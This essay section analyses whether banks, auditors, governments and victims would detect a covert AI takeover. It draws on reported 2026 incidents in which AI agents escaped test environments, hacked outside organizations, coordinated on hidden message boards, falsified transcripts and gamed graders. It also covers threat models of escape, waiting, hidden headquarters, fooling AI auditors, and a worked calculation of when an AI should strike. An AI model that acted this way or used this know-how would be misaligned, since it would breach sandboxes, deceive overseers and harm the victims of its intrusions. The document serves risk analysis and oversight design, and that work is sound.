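### Independent audits

An auditor can look for problems before anyone has complained, so Illinois's approach may be more useful against a hidden AI than a duty to report incidents, which depends on the developer noticing them first.

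An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditors may examine. If they only check whether a company follows its published safety procedures, an AI that has learned to satisfy those procedures will pass along with the company. Auditors would have a much better chance of detecting a takeover if they could compare the machines' own records with an AI's reports about those machines, just as comparing Madoff's reported trades with the clearing house's records would have exposed his fraud.

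Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. If developers choose and pay them, AI auditors could lose clients by exposing problems, as financial auditors do, and they have very few possible clients. But financial auditors improved after Enron, so AI audits might still work after a poor start.

### What the US government could detect

In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined how well the US federal government could handle an AI escaping control. In its scenario, an AI company uses its newest model to speed up research tenfold. Some employees think this endangers national security, but they do not know which office to call or whether anyone there would take them seriously.

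The study found weaknesses at every stage. An executive order by President Biden required developers to report the results of safety tests and the location of large computing clusters. But if researchers noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not have known whom to tell, and a senior official might have dismissed it, because an AI that is very good at AI research does not sound like a national emergency. If the warning had reached the White House, officials there would have had few plans for how to respond.

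To fix this, the study recommended regular interviews with employees of the leading AI companies, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants, and a dedicated office to plan for emergencies and hold drills. It also suggested monitoring public discussions and large purchases of AI hardware.

The federal part of this system weakened in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order and so removed the basis for the reporting requirements. In June 2025 his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute had been testing models under voluntary agreements, so it depended on the companies for access.

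Others have since built some of what the study recommended. California has an office that receives reports from developers and the public, the EU has a channel for whistleblowers, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has turned its search of posts on X into a "Loss of Control Observatory". But each collects different information. In spring 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote that nobody was monitoring real-world scheming across all AI models. In June, Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combined network data, financial records and government filings to look for an out-of-control AI. If an accounts clerk reported her strange cloud bill, an official would need the other evidence to see that it was more than a billing error.

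## Who noticed the unauthorised AI actions of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Nobody has reported that any of them was attempting a takeover. OpenAI's agents, for example, were working on tests and training exercises and looked outside them for help. But the agents left traces, so the incidents provide direct evidence of who notices such intrusions and how soon.

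The table lists five incidents in date order. Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and datasets, Gemini is Google's AI model, and Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When someone identified an AI as the cause | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organizations | From April | Anthropic was the first to report it | By July 30 | July 30 |
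| A Gemini model enters three companies | May | Unclear; the Wall Street Journal was the first to report it | By about September 19 | About September 19 |
| An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in August | August | About September 24 |
| OpenAI agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research system | June 26 to July 4 | OpenAI, on June 27 | June 27 | August 5 |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | An AI by July 16; OpenAI's agents on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |

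Google confirmed the Gemini incident only after the newspaper reported it. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

As far as anyone has reported, no auditor, bank, trader or regulator was the first to notice any of these incidents. This is little evidence of how good auditors and banks are at detection, because the agents were breaking into computers and seem to have moved little or no money. The incidents mainly test the victims, the developers and the press, which are three of the supposed detectors.

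### Two investigations of the same attack

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had tried to keep the agents in the test off the internet, but some got online and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

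Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly. Its engineers write in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its process for sorting security alerts, which uses language models, flagged the break-in. Other language models then helped it analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack material, so it ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

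This modestly supports the hope that AIs will help people catch other AIs. However, the attack could have ended sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced warnings during the attack, but the system didn't raise their priority and nobody connected them. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an employee within minutes on any day of the week.

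Finding out who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face took longer than noticing it. On July 16 the company announced that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the attack. It did not know whose system it was, or whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into helping or used a downloadable model without restrictions. Both possibilities assumed that someone had chosen to attack Hugging Face. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still presented the incident as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Hugging Face had identified the tool within days but could not yet know that no person had ordered the attack.

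The attack on Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI's agents partly by luck. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents inside the company's own systems. On July 20, staff investigating that alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because its attacker had used them.

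OpenAI's first public statement describes the company's role more favorably. It credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, but adds that OpenAI's security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The later technical report shows that OpenAI's alert concerned different activity, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had done nothing after July 13, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate. Hugging Face might still have identified the culprit, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI machine.

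Here two organizations settled the question in a day by comparing their records, which nobody did with Madoff's records and the clearing house's. This required a developer that kept records of its agents' actions and was willing to tell the victim about them. The hidden copy of Sable has no such owner, so a company it attacked would have only its own records.

### What OpenAI had already seen

The agents had behaved similarly since May. On May 8, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible training task, and the agent tried and failed to reach the internet. Within a week, agents were leaving each other messages on a shared system, which OpenAI had not intended. By May 26 they had used that system to get online, and around the same time an internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.

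On June 27, the day after agents gained administrator control of the shared system, a security tool raised an alert. Employees traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Responders did not discover that the agents had control of the shared system until July 5, after it had broken down late the previous day. They took the system offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the faults they knew about.

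Testing resumed on July 7, and by the following evening the agents had a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, or roughly ten a minute. They were fairly open about it in their written reasoning, where one wrote, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI shut down this method of communication on July 20.

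OpenAI's experience partly supports Hanson's view that owners would notice an AI's early growth. Employees saw signs of trouble within about three weeks of the first failed attempt, long before the agents attacked another company. But the case also shows that noticing can lead to little if the information doesn't reach the people who need it. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

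Axios reports that agents in one OpenAI training run increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and was credited with solving the task. A score like this hides the behavior from anyone who reads only the results, and rising revenue would do the same.

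Skeptics can reasonably answer that OpenAI was running the tests without the protections it uses in its public products, partly to see everything the models could do. OpenAI claims in its technical report that those protections would have identified the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI failed because it had switched off its detectors, and it can switch them on again. OpenAI says it is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning.

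Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that claim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at the week from July 7 to 13. Their agreement also excluded assessing the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation. The weakness was in internal testing, where Stix and colleagues had warned that outsiders would see least. An owner that monitors its experiments less closely than its products reverses the second part of Hanson's argument, because a new model's abilities appear first in the experiments.

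### Victims who heard it from the developer

The Medicare incident is much stronger evidence against the skeptics. An OpenAI agent obtained non-public Medicare statistics on June 18. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier training incidents. On September 10, 84 days after the agent's visit, it emailed a publicly listed government address. The prime minister disclosed the incident publicly about two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays within the government too.

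On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Kwon had some interest in saying so, because it makes OpenAI's late warning look more valuable. But the agency that runs Medicare had almost three months to find the breach before the email, and there is no sign that it did. Kwon also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so the AI agent's skill would not explain why the agency missed it.

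The agency had less to notice than Hugging Face did. OpenAI says its agent took no personal health records, and one agent reading some statistics is harder to spot than 700 agents spreading through a company's systems. The later stages of a takeover would probably look more like the Hugging Face case, but much of the preparation could consist of small thefts like the one from the agency.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, including the operators of at least five Australian government websites. Its review covers tests going back to November 2025. The company says it is using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of records for what its agents have been doing, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That is three and a half times as many chips as Sable runs on.

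This review could produce a much better estimate of how often victims notice an AI, in the way that the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients did for fraud. The estimate would be

P(victim notices, given an incident) ≈ organizations that had already noticed ÷ organizations that OpenAI told

For instance, if five of 100 organizations had noticed something before they heard from OpenAI, the estimate would be 5 percent. This would be rough, because some organizations might not admit that they had missed a break-in, others might have noticed it and blamed an ordinary hacker, and many of the incidents may have been too minor to deserve attention. But it would be more informative than any list of well-known cases, because it would include the victims who noticed nothing.

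Some potential victims do notice at once. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during tests of their hacking abilities. In one incident, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code. Maintainers routinely check contributions from strangers, and they can refuse bad code without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI is easier to stop when it needs someone's approval, and nobody had to approve each request to the Medicare portal.

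### How long human intruders stay hidden

Security companies have for years measured "dwell time", the time between an intruder's entry and detection. Their figures for human intruders give some idea of how quickly organizations might notice an AI. The next table puts the AI incidents at outside organizations beside figures from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers cases that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated in 2025.

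| Case | Days | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | About 2.5 | Entry until the victim cut off access |
| All intrusions investigated by Mandiant (median) | 14 | Entry until detection |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare | 84 | Entry until OpenAI told the government |
| Anthropic models in three organizations | 91 to 120 | First entry until Anthropic told the public |
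| Gemini model in three companies | 111 to 141 | Entry until Google's confirmation |
| Espionage (median) | 122 | Entry until detection |
| North Korean IT workers (median) | 122 | Entry until detection |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program for keeping hidden access (mean) | 393 | Entry until detection |

The ranges for Anthropic and Gemini reflect uncertainty about the day of the month on which the incidents began.

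Hugging Face noticed its intruder much sooner than the typical victim of a human intruder does. The other three AI figures are closer to the detection times for espionage, but they do not measure the same thing. The developers knew about the incidents before they announced them, so the figures overstate how long the developers took to notice. The figures may also understate how long the victims would have taken on their own, because the announcements alerted them. A spy who keeps coming back for four months is also easier to detect than an agent that visits once, so failing to notice the Medicare agent for 84 days is not as bad as missing a resident intruder for that long.

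Organizations detected 52 percent of Mandiant's cases themselves and heard about another 34 percent from outsiders. In the remaining 14 percent, the intruders told them, usually because they wanted a ransom. An AI preparing a takeover would have no reason to send a ransom note. It might also go undetected for longer if the victim depended on outsiders to notice it. The security website zerohunt quotes a summary of Mandiant's report that gives a median time to detection of about nine days for intrusions that organizations found themselves and 25 days for those they heard about from others.

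Waiting can also destroy evidence, because organizations commonly delete their system logs after 90 days, according to Mandiant. When OpenAI's email arrived, an organization with that policy would have been within a week of deleting its logs from June 18. If any of Anthropic's three organizations had the same policy and first heard of an April break-in on July 30, it would already have deleted the relevant logs and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what its model had done.

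Mandiant's figures probably overstate how well institutions detect intrusions, because they include only intrusions that somebody eventually found, at organizations that could hire a specialist to investigate. But the long delays involve skilled intruders who are trying to stay hidden, and the overall median is only two weeks. Two weeks may be a fair guess at how long an AI with the skills of an ordinary criminal could stay inside a well-defended company. Four months seems a better starting point for one that behaves like a spy.

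### What the count leaves out

Skeptics can point out that all five incidents became public within five months. Sable has to hide for three years, and Madoff's fraud went on for far longer. Discovering one incident can also expose others, as when the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to find the Medicare breach. If an AI needs many break-ins, investigators who discover one may find the others.

But the five-month limit depends partly on the date of the count. The earliest incident began in April 2026. In a count made in early October, an incident from April could have taken at most about 190 days to become public, and one from July 11 at most 88. Any incident that takes longer to become public would not be in the table yet. If an AI had broken into a company on April 1 and stayed hidden for as long as the average BRICKSTORM intruder, the company would not notice until the end of April 2027.

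The distortion was even greater in the summer. By July 15, all five incidents had happened, but the public knew about none of them and learned of all five only over the next ten weeks. Someone who argued then that AI agents were not breaking into other organizations, because the news would have come out, would have been wrong. There may be far fewer unknown incidents now that companies are searching for them, but the same argument would be no more reliable.

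The table is certainly incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious. This would reduce the selection effect, but it would still leave out any incidents that the developer's monitoring missed.

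Even the best-studied incident has gaps in its record. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, but in about 7 percent of these an agent had falsified the record of what it had done. Many of the transcripts were too long for a person to read in full. The researchers depended heavily on other AI agents to search them, and those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time.

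All the falsified entries the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognize. The agents also tried to alter the main records of their past actions, but the researchers found no case of them succeeding by July 13. This is evidence for the skeptics, because capable agents had worked hard to cover their tracks and had little success. But the researchers note that a good enough forgery might not be visible in a transcript. They also could not rule out that agents altered records later, after gaining more control over OpenAI's systems.

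The agents were trying to fool the software they thought would mark their work. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the worst examples he found was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents discussed their plans openly on a message board, which made them much easier to investigate than an AI that expects people to read what it writes. If an AI of similar ability were hiding from people, investigators probably could not hope to piece the story together much faster than Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

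A covert takeover would also involve far more activity than a weekend break-in, and each additional theft or purchase would be another chance to catch it. The incidents of 2026 don't show how these two differences balance out, because that depends on how the chances of detection combine over a long plan. They do suggest that detection depends heavily on the victim, and an AI that could choose its victims would prefer those less likely to notice. Hugging Face had staff and software looking for intruders and noticed within days, while the operator of the Medicare portal apparently noticed nothing.

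Investigators of a takeover might also lack the records that made the late discoveries possible. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach two months afterwards because it still had the records of what its agent had done. Once a model has copied itself to other people's machines, as Sable does, its developer has no record of what the copy does there, and the developer's logs could show, at most, that a copy had left.

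## When noticing does not stop a takeover

If a developer's logs show that a copy of its model has escaped, somebody still has to find the copy and shut it down. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this "correction" and thinks it could be easy or very hard. A laboratory that catches an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can switch the AI off. If an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, people may never find all the copies.

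The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously without assuming that institutions would notice nothing, and skeptics could accept most of what he writes about detection. He expects an AI to have more trouble gaining power once people have detected it and are trying to stop it. Governments, companies, banks, factories and computing clusters are likely to have some monitoring, and research and manufacturing can require equipment that is hard to hide. An AI might get around this by working where few people are watching, using a shell company or impersonating humans. In a footnote, he adds that misaligned AIs might at some point be able to operate openly, perhaps with some people's support. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent.

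Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, guesses in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that people would see some warning signs of a takeover, but he doubts that they could "nip it in the bud". He compares a takeover to a civil war or revolution, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to win together. The comparison only weakly supports his doubt, because governments have also used warning signs to arrest plotters before a revolt could begin.

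He gives a better reason elsewhere in the essay, where he supposes that AIs are about as capable as people but far more numerous. A rough assumption is that training such an AI, which might exist around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. People would already know that the copies existed, because they would mostly be doing authorized work on their owners' machines, but would still need to discover that the copies were working together against them.

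### Blaming criminals, states or accidents

Karnofsky thinks the AIs would want an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They could recruit people to buy the property and rent the machines. The headquarters would officially belong to humans, which could make it very hard for the authorities to recognize the danger. Even if only one AI escaped, its growth might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. A bank, a landlord and a cloud company could each have accurate records of this business without realizing that an AI was behind it.

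Kraus finds it unrealistic that intelligence agencies make this kind of mistake in the story of Sable. But Hugging Face needed days and information from OpenAI to learn whose agents had attacked it in July 2026.

An investigator who blames a person may also be reasoning correctly. Suppose that an AI acting on its own is behind one break-in in 10,000, and that she finds a clue that is 100 times as likely in such a case as in any other. The chance that an AI acted on its own rises to only about 1 percent, so she should still suspect a human. If such an AI were behind one break-in in 100, the same clue would raise the chance to about 50 percent.

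Nobody knows the real proportion, but the incidents of 2026 gave investigators good reason to raise their estimates. Some clues are getting weaker, though. Inhuman speed, for example, is poor evidence that an AI acted on its own if human criminals also use AI agents. The investigator then has to establish that nobody gave the order, which may be impossible without the records of whoever was running the agent.

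Developers could also mistake a sign of misalignment for an ordinary fault. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which weak AIs try to lie or gain unauthorized access and people notice and correct them. If later models misbehave less, developers might conclude that the earlier ones weren't intelligent enough to behave properly. But more capable models are also better at predicting what people will catch. Carlsmith points out that penalizing an AI for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. Developers would see fewer lies whether the AI had become honest or had only learned to avoid getting caught.

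Skeptics can answer that people don't need to identify the culprit to do something useful. A cloud company that thinks a gang has rented its machines with stolen money will close the account, and police who think they are raiding a gang's premises will take the computers away. This is a good answer if the AI has only a few accounts and machines, but an AI that sets up ten hidden sites a month and loses five to such raids still grows. Knowing that an AI was responsible would then matter, because it would give people a reason to look for all the copies at once.

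### Power that people hand over

Sable is conspicuous partly because it relies heavily on theft, fraud and sabotage. The takeover in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, needs much less of this. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its research, which then advances ten times as fast. This produces a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4, which the scenario's summary describes as "adversarially misaligned but deceptively compliant". The US government supports the company because it fears losing a race with China. People keep giving the AIs more work and authority because the AIs are good at the work.

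Earning money through good work instead of theft removes many of the traces that would expose Sable, because its customers, unlike theft victims, have no money to recover and nothing to report.

AI 2027 has two endings, and in both, the institutions that skeptics rely on do much of their job. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a whistleblower takes it to the press. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the people in charge carry on because they are afraid of falling behind China, and the AIs eventually kill everyone.

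*Takeover Not Required*, an essay giving the personal view of one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people would hand over power to AI "willingly and enthusiastically". Companies connect AI to whatever it can improve. In 2016, for instance, Google used an AI from DeepMind to reduce its server-cooling energy by 40 percent. Companies also tend to want the most capable AI available. An AI capable of threatening humanity would probably be among the most capable, so it would probably already be running important parts of the economy.

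The essay also argues that competition puts the cautious at a disadvantage. In its example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One has a team that tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

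That example leaves out what happens when the AI is wrong. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Firms therefore have a reason to limit what their software can do, even if nobody reviews each trade in advance. But such limits stop trades that are obviously too large or too frequent, so they would not stop an AI that made sensible trades while pursuing a long-term goal the firm did not share.

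Once people depend on an AI, switching it off would harm them. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. According to MIRI, anyone who then proposed removing the AI would seem to want to kill 100 patients a week. MIRI doubts that people would agree on a shutdown. The US already depended on electricity when Thomas Edison died in 1931. The government considered cutting off power for two minutes in his honor, but critics warned of the cost and the danger to life, and the country voluntarily dimmed its lights for one minute instead.

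Honoring an inventor is a poor test of what people would do to save themselves, as the essay partly acknowledges. In early 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks because of COVID-19, which disrupted life far more than two minutes without electricity would. Carlsmith gives other examples of restraint. Accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have refrained from cloning humans. But he also describes how warnings about climate change have not been enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

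A hidden AI threat might be more like climate change than COVID-19 in this respect. Hospitals were filling up in 2020, so governments could point to the harm they were trying to prevent. They would have much less to point to if an AI had done only good work, and experts would probably disagree about whether it was dangerous.

A takeover of this kind can be covert even when everyone can see that AIs are becoming more powerful, as in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 hides its goals, so people don't know they are giving power to a misaligned AI. This makes the takeover covert, at least until the whistleblower speaks up. If no AI hid anything, the loss of control would be passive instead.

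The skeptics said that an AI could not gather so much money and computing power without anyone noticing. *AI 2027* describes AIs that gather them openly, so a proponent who relies on this scenario instead of defending Sable's thefts concedes that narrower point. But most of the supposed detectors would then be irrelevant, because banks, auditors and chip sellers would find only legitimate business. The outcome would depend mainly on whether the developer could find out what the AI wanted, and whether anyone would act on that knowledge.

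The AI would also have to break the law eventually. An AI cannot own anything, so its owners could still cancel a contract or install a different model. To take over, it would have to stop them, and they would notice. By then they might be unable to do much about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it have already lost it. For example, a hospital might have every right to switch off its AI but be unable to treat its patients the next day without it. This danger is smaller where people keep an alternative ready, as hospitals do with backup generators.

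### Auditors that depend on AI

Auditors might have to rely on AI even if they would rather not. A human auditor can trace a sample of payments because fraudsters can produce only a limited number of convincing documents. If an AI can produce millions and change its methods every hour, the auditor will probably need another AI to keep up. The same applies to people who monitor software, markets or propaganda.

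In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a possible future in which AI systems run factories, invest money and audit companies. People can no longer follow the systems' decisions, so they judge the systems by their results, which are sometimes false. One system puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. Another, which runs a factory, colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent figures that do not correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt communications from the city and make everything look fine.

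People discover these failures and respond sensibly. When an audit turns out to be wrong, they retrain the systems on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They also audit the auditors and install so many cameras that if someone tampers with one, a hundred others will show it.

The systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually recognize as fraud, which works only as long as people can recognize it. After a while, most factories are making parts for other automated factories, and a person who takes one apart can't tell what the machines are for. She can ask an AI whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, but some AI auditors always tell her there is no problem, and others, trained to be more skeptical, always tell her there is one but can't demonstrate it in a way she would understand. In the end, machines disable the sensors and seize the data centers without any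 of this appearing in a report.

People lose their understanding gradually in this story. Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives one reason why that might happen. Someone who puts an AI to work today often has to understand the job quite well, but AI may take over the task of setting up other AIs too. Then nobody at the company would ever have known how the job was done.

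Christiano did not intend the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. The story takes place over about three years, and he thinks it would be much less frightening if progress were a lot slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. Unlike Sable, his AIs have no secret goal beyond keeping the reports good. He thinks the story would be fairly similar if they did, although the failure would usually come somewhat earlier.

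However, an auditor who uses an AI can check some of its claims herself. If it reports a suspicious payment, she can call the bank, and she can count the gold in a vault without an AI. Finding a fraud among a million transactions is difficult, but checking one transaction is often easy, so people can benefit from AIs they do not fully trust.

Having a person check an AI's reports works only when the AI reports something. If the AI flags one transaction in a million and says the rest are fine, the reviewer can't check them all, and a misaligned AI could leave out the one that matters. She could plant some false transactions to see whether the AI finds them, as airport managers test screeners with fake weapons. But an AI that recognized the test might report the planted frauds and not the real one.

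She could also use AIs from several companies, which would help if they failed in different ways. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes an AI that performs well only to avoid being modified, and stops once it no longer needs to. It argues that people could probably recover from one such failure, even if the AI controlled important infrastructure, but that as society relies on more automated systems, a simultaneous failure of many of them would eventually become impossible to recover from. If one company's AI is far ahead of the rest, she may not be able to get a second opinion at all, because only a copy of that AI could follow what it was doing.

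For now, auditors can still choose to check AIs' work themselves. The AIs that searched the records of the Hugging Face attack made mistakes, and human researchers eventually found those mistakes. Christiano's story is a warning about what could happen if people lose the ability to make such checks, but it gives little reason to think they have already lost it.

### An AI that waits

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that an AI could avoid suspicion by waiting. In his article for IAI, an AI spends decades building trust and becoming part of power grids, financial systems, hospitals and telecommunications. It might influence events through small changes in the advice it gives governments. An auditor who examined it during those decades might find only good work. People come to depend on it, and by the time it acts openly they can't resist.

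Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which a misaligned AI might behave well for a long time after its release, until something changed its incentives, such as a disaster caused by other misaligned AIs. It would not need to prepare anything itself, unlike an AI that builds a secret headquarters.

But not every AI would have a reason to wait. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* gives the example of an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes. A takeover would need more time than that, so it would not help. It would help only an AI whose goals extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it.

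Waiting also carries risks for the AI, mainly from its developer. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a forum post, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, or the company might abandon the model for a better one. If the new model had different goals, the old one would have gained nothing by waiting. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) mentions that the expansion of the universe also carries resources permanently out of reach every nanosecond, but that would matter little to an AI choosing between this year and next, since nearly everything would still be there.

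*Scheming AIs* (2023), also by Carlsmith, makes a related point. Suppose a model pretends to be aligned so that training won't change its goals. Even if this works, the models from that training run may never get a chance to escape, and a later model may get one instead. In that case, the earlier model gains from pretending only if the later one shares its goals.

Companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after releasing it. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario, competing companies move from one model to the next because any that slowed down would fall behind. A model that waited thirty years would have to survive many such replacements.

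The forum post suggests that an AI would weigh these risks against its improving chances of success. A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the risks. Suppose that an AI would have a 10 percent chance of success if it acted today, and that this rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 90 percent. Suppose also that each year there is a chance *h* that the AI loses its opportunity, because of retraining, replacement, discovery or a rival that acts first. If *p*(*t*) is its chance of success when it acts after *t* years, then

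overall chance of success = (1 − *h*)^*t* × *p*(*t*)

| Years waited | Chance of success if it can still act | Overall chance, *h* = 2% | Overall chance, *h* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 12% |
| 8 | 90% | 77% | 5% |
| 30 | 90% | 49% | 0.002% |

With a 30 percent yearly risk, the AI does best to act after two years, although it will probably fail. With a 2 percent risk, it should wait eight years. It should not wait for decades in either case, because its chances stop improving after the eighth year. Yampolskiy could reply that people's dependence would keep deepening for much longer, so the AI's chances would keep improving. But waiting longer would still make sense only if the yearly risk were very low.

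An AI in a hurry would strengthen the skeptics' case, because an attempt that is likely to fail is also likely to attract attention. The forum post concludes that the first takeover attempt might come from a weaker AI than people usually imagine. One reader expects some AIs to act too early even when it makes no sense, because they may not be good at this kind of planning. Another replies that by the time an AI had more than about a 5 percent chance of success, it would probably be fairly rational. A third doubts that a weak AI would attempt a takeover at all, since it could trade with people or try to persuade them instead.

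Carlsmith agrees that early failures would be valuable warnings, but he thinks there might be few of them. An AI may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the danger of getting caught. If AIs come to see both at nearly the same time, they might go from having no interest in power to hiding their interest, with little clumsy misbehavior in between.

An AI could also try to reduce the risks of waiting by influencing its successor's training, as Sable does, so that the next model has the same goals. It may have plenty of opportunities if it does much of its company's research. But tampering with training would be suspicious behavior that the company's staff could discover, so the AI would no longer just be waiting.

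The AI could instead escape by copying itself to hidden machines, where no developer could retrain or replace it. The copy could wait much longer, but it would have to find the machines and keep paying for them, so each year would give banks, cloud companies and the people acting as its fronts another chance to notice it. An AI that stays with its developer avoids this risk, but it may not last long enough to benefit from waiting.

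## Whether a covert takeover needs flawless execution

Every time a bill is due, somebody could notice an AI hiding on other people's machines. Sable has to avoid being stopped for three years while it steals, blackmails, sabotages its rivals and releases a virus. The flawless-execution objection is that nobody gets away with so many things in a row. Hanson's argument that foom depends on many assumptions has the same form, but he was asking how a dangerous AI could arise, while this objection is mostly about what it does afterwards.

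### What reviewers found implausible about Sable

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus writes that Sable gets past "obstacle after obstacle", and that people could make a takeover harder at each one. Researchers could be more careful when a model starts to think in a way they can't read. AI companies could guard their weights better, and biological laboratories could improve their security. Cheap language models could check everything a more capable model writes, including its emails.

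Kraus says that in the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. He calls such assumptions unrealistic today and "seriously implausible" in a future with AIs as capable as Sable.

Kraus may judge Galvanic a little too harshly. Another reviewer, Scott Alexander, notes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the company forbids Sable to improve itself and has a smaller AI watching for attempts. But Kraus's point about suspicion has become stronger since he made it in December 2025, because the incidents of 2026 gave investigators a reason to consider an AI as a suspect.

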